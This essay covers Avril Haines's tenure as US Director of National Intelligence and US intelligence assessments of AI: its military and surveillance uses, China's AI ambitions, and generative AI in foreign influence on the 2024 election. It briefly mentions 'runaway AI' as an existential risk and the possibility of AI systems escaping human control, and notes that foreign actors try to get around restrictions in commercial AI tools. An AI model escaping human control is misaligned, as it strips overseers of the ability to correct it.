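# Avril Haines on AI as a national security threat and intelligence tool

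## Avril Haines, her office and its long-range forecast of AI

Avril Haines is an American lawyer who served as US Director of National Intelligence (DNI) from 21 January 2021 to 20 January 2025. The DNI coordinates the intelligence community, the 18 US government organisations that collect and analyse intelligence, and is the president's principal intelligence adviser. During her tenure, OpenAI released ChatGPT, in November 2022, and generative AI (AI systems that produce text, images, audio or video on request) became a public concern. Haines had to deal with both adversaries' potential use of AI against the United States and her own agencies' desire to use it.

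Haines earned a physics degree at the University of Chicago in 1992, began a doctorate at Johns Hopkins but dropped it within months, ran a bookshop café in Baltimore, and then went to law school at Georgetown. From 2003 she worked mostly as a government lawyer, on treaties at the State Department, for the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and in the White House counsel's office. President Obama chose her as deputy director of the CIA in 2013, and in January 2015 she became his deputy national security adviser.

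Between the Obama and Biden administrations, she held research posts at Columbia University. She also consulted for Palantir Technologies, which sells data-analysis software, and worked for WestExec Advisors, a consulting firm whose clients include technology start-ups seeking Pentagon contracts. Those two jobs probably brought her closest to the commercial side of AI before 2021. Neither job was technical, and her published biographies list no technical posts in AI.

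After leaving office she took up a fellowship at Oxford to study the ethical culture of decision-making in national security, according to the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's *Our Next President*. On 28 September 2026 she became president of the Endowment, a think tank on international affairs. She began her statement in the Endowment's *Avril Haines Named Next Carnegie Endowment President* (2026) by listing "rapid technological change" among the things the world is grappling with, though she did not mention AI by name.

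### What a DNI controls

Congress created the post of Director of National Intelligence (DNI) in 2004, after inquiries into the attacks of 11 September 2001 found that the CIA and the FBI had each held information that nobody combined. Haines described how the intelligence community is organised in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines*, a public interview during the transition after the November 2024 election. Nine of its 18 organisations belong to the Defense Department. Two others are the CIA and the DNI's own staff, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). The rest are in the departments of State, Energy, the Treasury, Justice and Homeland Security.

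A DNI coordinates the intelligence agencies much more than she commands them. The CIA director reports to her, but Congress barred her from running the CIA herself. It also left the Pentagon in charge of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts communications, and of the agencies that build spy satellites and interpret their images. She oversees the national intelligence budget, sets some policies for the whole community, and is responsible for getting the president a daily brief that draws on all the agencies' work. Critics of the 2004 law thought these powers were too limited for a DNI to lead the community.

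Haines told the Council on Foreign Relations that ODNI receives well over a thousand requests a year from the White House and other policy offices for a coordinated view of some question. Yet the office she set up to steer the whole community's work on the drug trade, she said, has fewer than ten people. The same limits apply to AI, where a DNI can write common rules and push agencies towards common priorities, but most of the analysts, data and computers belong to others.

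### How a public assessment comes about

The National Intelligence Council, part of ODNI, writes assessments on behalf of the whole intelligence community. Its acting chair, Michael Collins, explained how it works in a podcast interview, SpyCast's *The National Intelligence Council with Michael Collins* (2024). The council then had 18 national intelligence officers, each with three to five deputies and each covering a region or a subject, such as technology.

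The process starts with collection. The CIA manages intelligence from human sources, the NSA from signals, and other agencies from satellites. A national intelligence officer then leads the drafting, though an analyst at the CIA or elsewhere can write the text. During coordination, analysts at the other agencies agree to the draft, ask for changes or dissent. Collins said he pressed his officers to look for disagreement, because a text bland enough for everyone to accept may end up without substance.

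Before the DNI presents a public assessment, officials must also decide how much they can release without exposing sources and methods. The best-known example is the Annual Threat Assessment, the intelligence community's public report on threats to the United States. The council prepares the report and the DNI's testimony, and the DNI delivers them to Congress.

Some sources are better evidence than others of what Haines herself thought about AI. An Annual Threat Assessment contains the agencies' agreed judgments, so it is strong evidence of what their analysts concluded but weak evidence of her own opinion, even though she presented it. Her prepared statements show what she was willing to stress in public, but staff may have supplied both the substance and the wording. Her unscripted answers to senators and interviewers are the best evidence of what she believed, though they are the most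 loosely worded and no other agency has agreed to them.

Haines's account at the Council on Foreign Relations illustrates how little of a prepared statement might be her own. Before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, she had to brief allied governments that doubted the warning and suspected Washington of exaggerating. She said that she took her talking points from the analysts and never cleared them with policy officials. She brought a senior military analyst to NATO to answer questions, and she briefed separately from the secretaries of state and defence so that allies would not see the intelligence agencies as a tool of policy. If she prepared her remarks on AI in the same way, they contain the analysts' view, with little from the White House or from Haines herself. But she was describing her conduct in one crisis that was not about AI, so she may not have prepared those remarks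 in the same way.

Even in unscripted answers, Haines sometimes reports other people's opinions. When the interviewer asked about China, Russia, Iran and North Korea as an axis, part of her reply was what "our analysts" would caution. She was plainly giving her own opinion when an audience member asked whether the country was safer because her job existed, and she admitted to bias and then said yes.

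### A forecast that she inherited

The first large publication on AI under Haines was the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* (2021), an unclassified study of the next two decades. The council has published a Global Trends report every four years since 1997 to give each administration a long view early in its term. This edition is dated March 2021, and ODNI released it on 8 April, as Sewell reported in *ODNI Releases Global Trends Report, Forecasting Challenges Over Next Two Decades* (2021).

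The National Intelligence Council's *Foreword* says the forecast gives the council's own perspective, not the official, coordinated view of the intelligence community or US policy, so quoting it as the position of Haines or the agencies would be a mistake. The *Foreword* also calls the forecast more speculative than most intelligence assessments. Officers from several agencies took part in workshops and reviewed drafts, but this was not the formal agreement that a coordinated judgment requires.

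Most of the work was also done before she took office. The National Intelligence Council's *GT2040 Acknowledgements* thanks the political scientist John Ikenberry for his help "throughout three years of research", which puts the start at about 2018. Stewart Patrick of the Council on Foreign Relations, quoted in the online magazine Impakter, described the study as "undertaken during the Trump administration". By the end of March 2021, Haines had been in office for less than ten weeks.

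Gale, a foresight adviser at the US foreign aid agency, wrote in *The NIC's Global Trends 2040 Report* (2021) that Haines, then the incoming DNI, reviewed the forecast before it went to President Biden and Congress. Gale did not mention any change that Haines made. Haines probably inherited a nearly finished text and let it go forward, which shows little more than that she found it fit to publish.

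She also promoted the study, introducing it by video message on 9 June 2021 at the US Institute of Peace (USIP), a body that Congress founded to work on preventing conflict, as USIP's *Global Trends 2040* records. USIP quoted her as saying that "the world will face more intense and cascading global challenges". The same words appear in the introduction that the council had published two months earlier, so in this case at least, her prepared statement used the analysts' own prose. Neither of the two remarks that USIP quoted was about AI.

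### What the council expected of AI by 2040

The technology chapter of the National Intelligence Council's *Global Trends 2040* mostly lists broad expectations. AI would transform almost all industries and disrupt the global labour force, creating some kinds of job and eliminating others. Many people would work in teams with machines, and countries would need to retrain workers to hold down unemployment. New AI tools would be available around the world, and developing countries could adopt the latest advances quickly, but the states able to pay for AI early would have disproportionate advantages.

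The council expected countries that built AI into their armed forces to gain strong advantages, and it expected new techniques for confusing an enemy's AI. It warned that widespread adoption raised the risk of misuse and of unintended fighting or escalation. ODNI's *Deeper Looks*, a companion paper on warfare to 2040, added that future war could be deadlier without being more decisive.

The National Intelligence Council thought authoritarian governments would likely exploit the growing mass of data to monitor and even control their populations. Cameras and other sensors, combined with AI, would track people and vehicles, and privacy and anonymity might effectively disappear. Companies and other organisations would also be able to use deepfakes, which are realistic but false audio, images or video of a person, made or altered with AI. The council feared that synthetic media could destabilise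 societies on a scale far beyond the disinformation of 2021.

The council made almost no firm claims about human-level AI. A chart running from 1970 to 2060 classes autopilots, spam filters, facial recognition and self-driving vehicles as "narrow" AI, which performs one specific task. It places artificial general intelligence (AGI) beyond these. The council defined AGI as a future system that might match or exceed a human's understanding and capacity to learn. The chart's label reads "AGI emergence and capability are unclear" and gives no date or probability. Elsewhere, the chapter lists "runaway AI" as an existential risk, alongside engineered pandemics and nuclear war. The council described such events as unlikely and hard to forecast, and recommended preparing for them in advance.

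In the foreword, the council named technology as one of four areas where the data allowed projections with "a reasonable degree of confidence". The technology chapter, however, opens with a warning that timelines are uncertain and that the path from basic science to a transforming application is hard to see. Its forecasts vary in certainty: AI "will" disrupt labour and confer military advantage, authoritarian governments "are likely" to exploit data, and privacy "may" vanish. None of its AI forecasts includes a percentage, and almost all give 2040 as their only date. For connected devices, by contrast, the council cited a checkable estimate of 64 billion by 2025.

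Secret intelligence would not have improved the forecast much. Gregory Treverton, who chaired the council during President Obama's second term, observed in *Global Trends* (2021) that hardly any secret information helps with questions more than a year or so ahead. He judged that the study's real horizon was five to ten years, shorter than its title implied. By that measure, late 2026 is a fair time to review it.

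Early evidence supports the council's forecast that AI would disrupt jobs. In its *Preliminary Findings Task Force Report* (2026), the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a US think tank on technology and national security, reported signs of rising productivity and some pressure on occupations exposed to AI, with particular concern for entry-level jobs. The council based its view of who would be affected largely on past automation. It noted in 2021 that automation had so far replaced mostly middle-skill workers such as machine operators, and it thought AI would probably follow the trend of earlier waves of innovation. The SCSP task force holds that AI "is not mere automation", but it describes its evidence as preliminary, and that evidence does not settle whether the older pattern will return.

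The council's military forecast has already proved partly correct. Defense One's *US intelligence elevates AI as a top global threat in new report* (2026) describes an Annual Threat Assessment in which AI is a major theme and the agencies note its use in combat. That use shows that AI has been adopted, but not that it gives the "strong advantages" the council predicted. Defense One also pointed out that the 2026 assessment omits disinformation, one of the council's chief worries in 2021. The omission reflects what the agencies chose to publish under a different administration and is not evidence that the danger has shrunk.

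The chapter has aged worst on generative AI. The council wrote about fake video, but not about software that drafts essays, writes computer code or answers questions on almost any subject. Its chart included only machines that perform one task and, from some unknown date, machines that match people (AGI) or exceed them. ChatGPT, released less than twenty months after publication, fit neither category because it could attempt a great many tasks but did some of them badly.

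This looks more careless in hindsight than it was. Treverton complained in June 2021 that the study lacked "wild cards", unlikely developments with large consequences, but a leap in AI was not among those he proposed: the break-up of the United States, China's peaceful absorption of Taiwan, the use of a nuclear weapon, and the sudden collapse of Russia or Saudi Arabia.

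## How AI strengthens adversaries, in her assessments and testimony

Unlike *Global Trends 2040*, the Annual Threat Assessment mostly covers the coming year and contains the agencies' agreed judgments, so it is a better record of what US analysts thought adversaries were doing with AI while Haines was in office. She presented four editions to Congress, from 2021 to 2024.

### Four annual assessments

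At first, the agencies listed AI alongside computing, biotechnology and manufacturing as fields that deserved extra attention, in ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the US Intelligence Community* (2021). Haines gave it even less room in her opening remarks to senators, ODNI's *DNI's Final ATA Oral Remarks to SSCI* (2021), mentioning it once, fourth in a list of seven technologies.

In 2022, the agencies largely repeated their 2021 judgment on Chinese technology, again writing that China "will remain the top threat to U.S. technological competitiveness", according to the Washington Examiner's *US intelligence views China as 'unparalleled' long-term priority*. They used the same phrase in 2023.

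The U.S. Intelligence Community (2023) then made two larger changes. It wrote that AI and biotechnology were spreading faster than companies and governments could "shape norms, protect privacy, and prevent dangerous outcomes". It also added a section on digital authoritarianism, the first in any Annual Threat Assessment, according to DefenseScoop's *Haines* (2023). Haines repeated both points in her testimony, *DNI Haines Opening Statement on the 2023 Annual Threat Assessment*, largely in the analysts' words. She introduced them as "two indirect threats", after long passages on China, Russia and the war in Ukraine.

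The analysts stopped taking in new information on 18 January 2023, seven weeks after ChatGPT's release, and their technology section does not mention generative AI. A year later, ODNI's *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2024) mentions it in connection with China, Russia, drug research and repression. Haines (2024) also departed further from the analysts' text in *DNI Haines Opening Statement As Delivered on the 2024 Annual Threat Assessment* than she had the year before.

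| Year | What the agencies judged | Countries | What was new | What Haines told Congress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | ODNI listed AI among technologies that needed extra attention | China; Russia for military AI | First edition under Haines | AI named once, in a list |
| 2022 | China remained the top threat to US technological competitiveness, the Washington Examiner reported | China | Wording on this point almost unchanged | China still the top priority, despite the war in Ukraine |
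| 2023 | AI was spreading faster than anyone could set norms for it | China above all | A section on digital authoritarianism | Both main points, mostly in the analysts' words |
| 2024 | AI was entering its "industrial age", with large economic effects and new dangers, ODNI wrote | China and Russia | Generative AI | Xi Jinping's reliance on AI for growth; false content in languages its makers do not know |

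### How AI could do harm

In 2024 ODNI reported that China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), were researching AI for missile guidance, for detecting and identifying targets, and for autonomous systems. The PLA also wanted technology that could process information "at scale and machine speed", so that commanders could plan and fight across several domains at once. But the agencies described AI research, not AI weapons in service, and they thought China's lack of recent combat experience would probably make its forces less effective. In 2021 they had reported that a shortage of resources led Russia to narrow its own research to a few technologies, including military AI.

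Later assessments drew on the use of AI in actual wars. Defense One reported that the 2025 edition highlighted Russia's use of AI on the battlefield, particularly against drones. In 2026 the agencies added that AI had helped armed forces pick targets and reach decisions faster, though that is not evidence that the PLA can do the same.

AI makes large hauls of data more useful to spies. In its 2023 assessment, the U.S. Intelligence Community warned that adversaries saw data as a strategic resource. It said they were collecting everything from Americans' personal details to commercial and government records, and analysing it to improve their espionage, influence operations and attacks. It also judged that China's AI and data analytics "could expand beyond domestic use". By 2024 the agencies had dropped the hedge and wrote that China was rapidly improving these capabilities "for intelligence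 operations". The change in wording is small, but it is one of the clearest examples in these assessments of the agencies making a judgment on AI firmer.

On disinformation, ODNI wrote in 2024 that China was experimenting with generative AI, while Russia was making deepfakes and working on ones that could fool experts. The agencies thought people in war zones and unstable countries might be among the most valuable targets. Haines told senators that with generative AI, foreign propagandists "no longer need to master a language" to produce believable falsehoods. This probably helps small groups more than it helps Russia or China, which could already afford linguists.

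The agencies said much less about AI's use in cyberattacks and weapons. In 2024 they covered both in one sentence about AI's possible "unintended consequences", which included "AI-generated computer viruses or new chemical weapons". They did not mention AI in their sections on Chinese and Russian cyber operations or on chemical and biological weapons, where a reader would look for firm evidence that an adversary was using it for either purpose.

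The agencies explained that machine-learning models speed up the search for medicines by predicting how a compound will behave in the body, which spares chemists work on compounds that won't succeed. Someone looking for a poison could presumably use the same method, but the agencies did not say so.

FBI Director Christopher Wray, not Haines, gave the sharpest public warning about AI and hacking in 2024. CyberScoop's *Intelligence officials warn pace of innovation in AI threatens US* (2024) reported that he feared China would steal American AI models and use them to strengthen its hackers. A week earlier, authorities in California had arrested a Chinese national accused of taking AI material from Google, his former employer. By March 2026, Haines's successor, Tulsi Gabbard, could cite an actual attack, an August 2025 extortion campaign in which, according to Defense One, the attackers used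 an AI tool against governments, health and emergency services, and religious institutions.

Neither Haines nor the agencies raised the possibility of AI systems escaping human control in the technology sections of the 2021, 2023 and 2024 assessments, her opening statements in those years or her 2023 speech on digital repression. The closest they came was a 2023 reference to "dangerous outcomes", which the agencies did not define.

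The one-year horizon explains only part of this omission. The agencies looked as far ahead as 2049 when discussing the PLA, and the National Intelligence Council had already listed "runaway AI" as an existential risk in *Global Trends 2040*. A more likely reason is that the agencies organised the assessment around adversaries, and an AI system that escapes its developers' control is not an adversary in the usual sense. In 2026 the agencies added a warning that autonomy in warfare needs careful human engineering before wide deployment, but that is a narrower concern about how armed forces use AI.

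### China's goals and means

In 2021 ODNI wrote that China aimed to lead in various emerging technologies by 2030, and that Beijing saw AI as critical to its military and economic future. The 2025 assessment, published after Haines left office and quoted by Defense One, described a national strategy to displace the United States as the "most influential AI power by 2030".

Haines began her own explanation, in 2024, with China's economy. Growth was slowing, the population was ageing and youth unemployment was about 14.9 per cent. She told senators that President Xi was counting on AI, robotics and other advanced technology to raise productivity, but increasingly feared that the United States could interfere. China was therefore trying to depend less on foreign technology, and also working harder to "acquire, steal, or compel the production of" other countries' intellectual property. If she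 was right, American pressure was helping to drive the behaviour that Washington complains about. Haines did not draw that conclusion, which would have taken her into policy, a subject she usually left to others.

The agencies described several ways in which China was pursuing these goals:

- **Money.** In 2023 a large state-owned enterprise signalled that it would put at least $13.7 billion into emerging industries, including AI and advanced chips. The agencies expected slower growth to have little effect on spending of this kind.
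- **Data.** China was collecting genetic and health data from its entire population. It had also obtained Americans' health data by buying or investing in US companies and by hacking.
- **Talent and foreign technology.** Beijing recruited scientists, joined research partnerships and bought into foreign firms. It also used espionage. Chinese law requires companies to share technology and information with the military and the intelligence services, so a legitimate partnership could end up serving either.

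Chips were China's weak point. The U.S. Intelligence Community forecast in 2023 that China's share of world chip-making capacity would rise from 11 per cent in 2019 to 18 per cent in 2025, but that most of its new factories would make older types because Western export controls had made advanced chips difficult to produce. A year later ODNI reported that China had made progress on more advanced 7-nanometre chips for phones and cryptocurrency mining. It still expected China to struggle to make the best chips well and in volume without extreme ultraviolet lithography, the technique that prints the finest circuits. Dominance in older chips could make foreign buyers dependent on China, but it would help much less in building the most capable AI.

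The agencies also reported that in June 2022 China had 173 of the world's most powerful supercomputers and the United States had 128. This comparison is weaker than it looks because the number of machines doesn't measure a country's total computing power, let alone the quality of its AI.

In 2026 the agencies called China "the most capable competitor" to the United States in AI. Defense One quoted their view that China was driving adoption "at scale" at home and abroad, with the help of its talent, data, government funding and foreign partnerships. The assessments under Haines had also cited talent, data and government funding, so the basic judgment has lasted. Adoption matters because a country can gain a great deal by using AI widely even if another country builds the best models. "Most capable competitor" implies that the United States is still ahead, but doesn't indicate how far.

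In 2024 the intelligence agencies called Chinese companies world leaders in voice and image recognition, video analytics and mass surveillance technologies. Haines gave a speech in 2023 on how governments use such tools.

### The speech on digital repression

Haines gave the fullest account of her views on the subject in *Digital Authoritarianism*, a speech and question session at the Carnegie Endowment on 24 April 2023. She used "digital repression" to mean the use of censorship, false information, mass surveillance and spyware to suppress public debate. She said it was a critical threat to national security because these methods weaken democracy abroad as they spread from country to country.

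Haines described different models in China, Russia and Iran. China relied most on technology, and its "smart cities" used the same systems to manage traffic and watch residents. Russia relied on laws and institutions, blocking more than 5,000 websites and setting prison terms of up to 15 years for spreading "false information" about the war in Ukraine. Iran cut off the internet during protests, with 18 shutdowns in 2022.

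Governments can do most of this without AI, using much older tools to block a website, jail a journalist or switch off a network. Haines described two main roles for AI. Facial recognition and automated analysis let a government watch far more people than its police could follow, and generative AI makes false information more sophisticated and so harder to counter. She expected governments to learn quickly how to use "automated surveillance and identity resolution techniques". Identity resolution links scattered records to a single person.

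In the question session, Dan Baer, a senior vice president at Carnegie, asked her what the real risks of AI were. She replied that there was "no way" she could claim to understand all the implications of generative AI for the intelligence community, "let alone the world". She was more certain that it would make important developments harder to foresee, a serious problem for agencies whose job is to give warning, and that it would help authoritarian governments with disinformation, although she thought it might also provide some tools for fighting back. Her admission was reasonable five months after ChatGPT's release, and franker than anything in her prepared statements on AI.

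Baer also asked why she was raising the alarm then. Her answer gave China a smaller role than her speech had. She said the pandemic had moved more of people's lives online, while spyware and similar tools had become cheap and easy to buy. A leader who wanted to copy the Chinese or Russian model could now buy much of what was needed, she said, whether or not Beijing or Moscow was promoting it. If she was right, pressure on China alone would not solve the problem, because the demand comes from the leaders who buy the tools.

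As remedies, she suggested conditional export licences, limits on how governments store and combine data, and technical standards that build in protection for democracy as engineers already build in cybersecurity. She also mentioned homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on data without decrypting it. She told Baer that she had gone into law believing it was the way to change society, but had come to think that culture and institutions could matter more.

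### Who buys facial recognition from China

Haines said in the speech that China has a comparative advantage in exporting facial recognition AI, a claim researchers can test with trade data. Autocracies and weak democracies are more likely to import the technology from China than from other countries, and more likely to turn to China for it during political unrest.

She named no source, but the claim closely matches the findings of four economists, Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023). They used data on international deals to compare the buyers of Chinese surveillance AI with those of American AI and of other advanced Chinese technologies. Only Chinese surveillance AI went disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. This comparison is the most persuasive part of the study, because if such governments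 simply preferred cheap Chinese goods, or simply wanted AI, the same tilt should have appeared in the other exports.

The finding about unrest is harder to interpret. A government that buys cameras in a year of protests may be reacting to them, or it may have provoked them by tightening its control earlier. The economists also found that these imports coincided with a decline in the quality of political institutions, but that does not show the cameras caused it. It is also unclear from the deals whether the equipment worked or whether China's government had pushed the sale. The evidence supports what Haines said about who buys and when, but it is weaker support for her broader argument that exports of this kind make it "easier for authoritarians to prevail".

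### AI as a contest between states

Baer questioned the idea of a contest between democracy and authoritarianism, which President Biden had put at the centre of his foreign policy. He suggested that many countries heard it as an American demand to choose sides. Haines called this mainly a policy question, but observed that China had gone from boasting that its system worked better than democracy to offering "an alternative path".

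Baer's point was about diplomacy, but a more basic objection to treating AI chiefly as a contest between states is that some of its dangers do not depend on who is winning. In 2023 the agencies worried mainly that AI was spreading faster than anyone could set rules for it. That applied at least as much to American companies as to Chinese ones, and an American company had released ChatGPT. If the United States responds to Chinese progress by building faster, it may keep its lead and make this problem worse. A focus on rivals can also make it awkward to criticise partners. When an audience member asked about digital coercion by partners such as India and Turkey, Haines again left the answer to policymakers.

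The best reply is that intelligence agencies exist to report on foreign threats, while other parts of government regulate American companies. An agency can warn about China's plans without recommending a race. Haines also told the Carnegie audience that authoritarian regimes were not the only governments engaged in digital repression, and that worries about such practices "creeping into our own system" should be open for discussion. Most of the standards she proposed would apply to surveillance by democracies as well as autocracies.

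This is a good defence of Haines and the agencies, who did the job Congress gave them. But it does not help a policymaker who relies on the Annual Threat Assessment to judge which dangers of AI are greatest, because a document about foreign adversaries will tend to make AI look like a problem they cause.

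## Generative AI and foreign interference in the 2024 election

Haines made her fullest public case about AI and elections on 15 May 2024, before the Senate Intelligence Committee. Officials from the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps states protect their voting systems, testified with her. She spoke mostly about influence operations, which try to shape opinion. US agencies use "election interference" more narrowly, to mean efforts to disrupt the country's ability to hold an election, according to the Foreign Malign Influence Center's *FMI Primer* (2024). The center was the part of ODNI that coordinated work on these threats. Haines had opened it in September 2022 on Congress's orders.

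### How AI helps a foreign operation

Haines (2024), in *DNI Haines Opening Statement as Delivered to the SSCI*, described three trends that made elections harder to protect: more foreign actors wanted to influence elections, more commercial firms could run influence campaigns, and generative AI was lowering the cost of fairly sophisticated ones.

These trends reinforce one another. AI lets a small group produce enough material for a campaign that once needed a large staff. A government can then pay a marketing or public relations firm to spread the material. Investigators who trace a fake news story may find the firm but not its client. The list of suspects also grows as more groups learn to make such stories.

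In the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence hearing transcript *An Update on Foreign Threats to the 2024 Elections* (2025), Haines explains that governments like to use contractors because they move faster than intelligence services and are often better at running influence campaigns. The intelligence agencies counted at least 48 countries where such firms helped to manipulate information in 2020. ChatGPT came out two years later, so governments don't need AI to hide behind a contractor. Darren Linvill, who studies these campaigns at Clemson University, told PolitiFact that a handful of people can now produce and spread a fabricated story in a couple of days. He credited email and automatic payments as well as AI.

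Haines's main example was a fake recording that appeared online two days before Slovakia's parliamentary elections of September 2023. In it, a candidate appeared to discuss with a journalist how to rig the vote. Signs of AI manipulation soon revealed that it was fake, but news organisations struggled to expose it because Slovak law restricts campaigning and media commentary in the last 48 hours before an election. The candidate lost a close election. Haines did not claim that the recording caused the defeat, and a narrow loss is weak evidence that it did. The example is better evidence that timing matters, since a fake released when few people can respond does not have to be convincing for long.

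Haines called Russia the most active foreign threat to US elections and said Iran was increasingly aggressive. She said China was growing more confident that it could influence elections but still worried about getting caught. She had no information that China would do more in the 2024 presidential race than in 2020.

Three weeks earlier, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, she had called Russia "quite sophisticated" with new technologies and China "not quite as sophisticated" in its use of generative AI (CSIS, *Global Security Forum 2024*, 2024). An interruption cut her off just after that, so she may have been about to qualify the comparison.

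### Deciding whether to warn anyone

When the agencies discover a foreign operation, they have to decide whether to tell its target, the public or nobody. ODNI's *Overview of the Process for the Executive Branch to Notify the Public* gives the steps:

1. ODNI receives relevant foreign intelligence and convenes a Credibility Assessment Group, in which experts from several intelligence agencies judge how far to trust it.
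2. Where appropriate, ODNI passes their assessment to an Experts Group of senior officials from those agencies and from the departments of Defense, Justice, the Treasury and Homeland Security. This group considers whether to recommend a private notice or a public one.
3. If the experts recommend a private notice, the FBI, Homeland Security or both deliver it to the target, such as a candidate.
4. If they recommend a public notice, the DNI convenes a Leaders Group of four cabinet secretaries, the attorney general and the heads of the CIA, the FBI, CISA and the NSA. The leaders decide whether to go public, what kind of notice to give and which agency should give it.

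Officials also weigh the risk to intelligence sources, how specific the information is, and whether a notice would make the operation less effective. Under the rules, partisan politics must play no part in the decision, and a notice must not be intended to chill political speech.

Because the DNI convenes the last group but does not decide alone, Haines had trouble answering when Marco Rubio, the committee's vice chairman, asked who would tell Americans that a video was fake if a convincing fake of a candidate appeared just before the vote. He cited a CNN report of an exercise in which senior officials faced a similar problem and nobody volunteered. Haines had not attended the exercise but said she understood the report to be inaccurate.

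Haines told Rubio, "I could be the person that goes out and makes that determination." When he asked whether that was settled, she said that a state or local official might sometimes be better placed to speak first, and that the notification process would decide. She also demonstrated how this could work, using a fake video in that day's news that claimed a CIA-backed "troll farm" was meddling in the election. She attributed the video to a Russian-affiliated group called Storm-1516 and told the senators that its claim was "patently false".

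Angus King of Maine called the notification framework "a bureaucratic nightmare" and said a notice in February about a November election would be useless. Haines replied that officials could reach a decision within 48 hours and were trying to do it faster.

King thought the government should reveal when a message came from abroad, whether or not it was true, because he did not want federal officials to become "the truth police". Rubio wanted someone to say that a video was fake even if nobody knew who had made it. The written procedure suits King's approach better because it begins with foreign intelligence, so a fake of unknown origin might never enter it. Haines herself said that AI makes origins harder to establish. She assured Rubio that there would be a statement about such a fake, but did not explain how the process would produce one.

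Haines was firmer about falsehoods from Americans. When James Risch of Idaho asked whether she would correct former intelligence officials who misled voters, she said this was not part of her responsibility.

The CISA director, Jen Easterly, gave an example of local officials responding well. Shortly before New Hampshire's primary, voters received an automated call in which a fake version of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. The operation was domestic. The state's attorney general told people to ignore the call, its secretary of state repeated the message across the media, and turnout was higher than he had expected. The case supports Haines's reluctance to promise that she would always speak first.

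### What ODNI reported before the vote

On 9 July, Haines began regular public updates on foreign threats to the election with *Statement from Director of National Intelligence Avril Haines* (2024). The table combines the findings on AI from ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Mid-September 2024* (2024) with those on each country's aims from its *Election Security Update as of Early October 2024* (2024).

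| Country | Presidential race | Other races | Use of AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | Preferred Trump | Favoured congressional candidates likely to oppose aid to Ukraine | The most election content of the three, in text, images, audio and video |
| Iran | Preferred Harris | No activity seen | Social media posts and fake news articles, in English and Spanish |
| China | Did not seek to influence it | Targeted congressional candidates it saw as a threat, especially over Taiwan | AI news anchors and fake profile pictures, used to sow division but not to change election results |

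In the September update, ODNI judged that generative AI was helping to "improve and accelerate aspects of foreign influence operations" but that the intelligence community had not seen it "revolutionize such operations". An ODNI official told reporters at a briefing that "information operations are the threat, and AI is an enabler" (Connecticut Public, 2024).

This is compatible with what Haines said in May, because cheaper production can increase a threat without transforming it. But she also said that AI was enabling more groups to run targeted campaigns, and the updates contain little evidence of that. They mention other countries, such as Cuba, but don't suggest that AI was the reason they got involved.

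ODNI thought the danger from foreign AI content depended on whether its makers could get around the restrictions in commercial AI tools undetected, develop sophisticated models of their own, and get the content to the right people. According to The Washington Times (2024), an official said foreign actors were "behind in each of these three areas". Distribution is probably the hardest of these to overcome, because better models make fakes easier to produce and more convincing but do not supply an audience that trusts the account posting them.

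ODNI's *Election Security Update as of Late October 2024* (2024) reported no information that any foreign actor intended to compromise the running of the election. The agencies also judged it almost certain that no foreign actor could alter enough of the process to change the presidential result without detection.

### The false accusations against Tim Walz

The late October update also attributed to Russia false claims about Tim Walz, the Democratic candidate for vice president and a former teacher. CBS News' *Russian disinformation groups promoting false claims about Gov. Tim Walz, experts say* traced how they spread. On 5 October John Mark Dougan, a former Florida sheriff's deputy living in Russia, interviewed an anonymous man online who said that Walz had abused him as an exchange student. On 16 October a video appeared in which a man calling himself Matthew Metro, the name of a former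 student at Walz's school, made a similar accusation. The Washington Post found the real Metro, who was not the man in the video and said he had never met Walz.

Linvill linked at least two of the claims to Storm-1516, the group that Haines had named in May. He recognised its habit of presenting an accusation through a supposed victim. Researchers did not link another claim to Russia. It came from an American-themed account called "Black Insurrectionist" and relied on screenshots of doctored emails.

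Klepper (2024), in *Russian operatives are targeting Tim Walz, spreading viral disinformation*, reported that an ODNI official announced the Russian attribution on 22 October, after private researchers had already made the connection. The announcement came six days after the Metro video appeared and two weeks before the election. The delay includes the time analysts needed to investigate, so it does not directly test the 48 hours that Haines had promised King. But with the same delay, a fake released on the final weekend would not have been attributed until after the election.

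It is unclear whether anyone used AI to make the Metro video. ODNI reported only signs of manipulation. Two specialists disagreed in *Deepfake or cheapfake?* (Williams, 2024). Andrew Lensen, of Victoria University in Wellington, thought the video was probably a deepfake, pointing to teeth that merged and eyebrows that moved oddly. Hany Farid, of the University of California, Berkeley, tested the voice, face and lip movements and thought an impersonator was more likely. Euronews (2024) ran the video through TrueMedia.org, a detection service, which found AI manipulation in both the sound and the picture.

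The US Treasury gave more detail when it imposed sanctions at the end of December. According to its announcement, *Treasury Sanctions Entities in Iran and Russia*, Russian military intelligence, the GRU, had directed and paid a Moscow organisation called the Center for Geopolitical Expertise. Its staff used generative AI to write false stories quickly and spread them over at least 100 websites that imitated real news outlets, so that the stories seemed to confirm one another. The GRU also helped pay for a server to run the AI tools, so the organisation could avoid foreign hosting companies that would have blocked it.

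The Treasury also said that the organisation had manipulated a video to make baseless accusations against a vice-presidential candidate, but did not say whether it had used AI to do so. The clearest use of AI in this operation was therefore to mass-produce articles, which is closer to speeding up influence operations than to transforming them. But the private server and the network of websites also show that a determined state was working to overcome the obstacles of detection and distribution that ODNI had described three months earlier.

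On 4 November, the day before the election, ODNI (2024) issued a joint statement with the FBI and CISA attributing to Russia a video about supposed election fraud in Arizona. Arizona's secretary of state had already refuted the video, so the public did not have to rely on Haines alone for the correction.

### What AI content changed

ODNI's updates give no figures for how much AI content Americans saw or how many votes it changed. The claims about Walz drew millions of views, but that total includes claims with no known Russian link, and view counts don't measure persuasion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argued that AI's persuasive power in studies has not carried over into the real world. The argument rests on a lack of evidence, and a small effect on a national election would be very hard to detect, but a large one should have left some trace.

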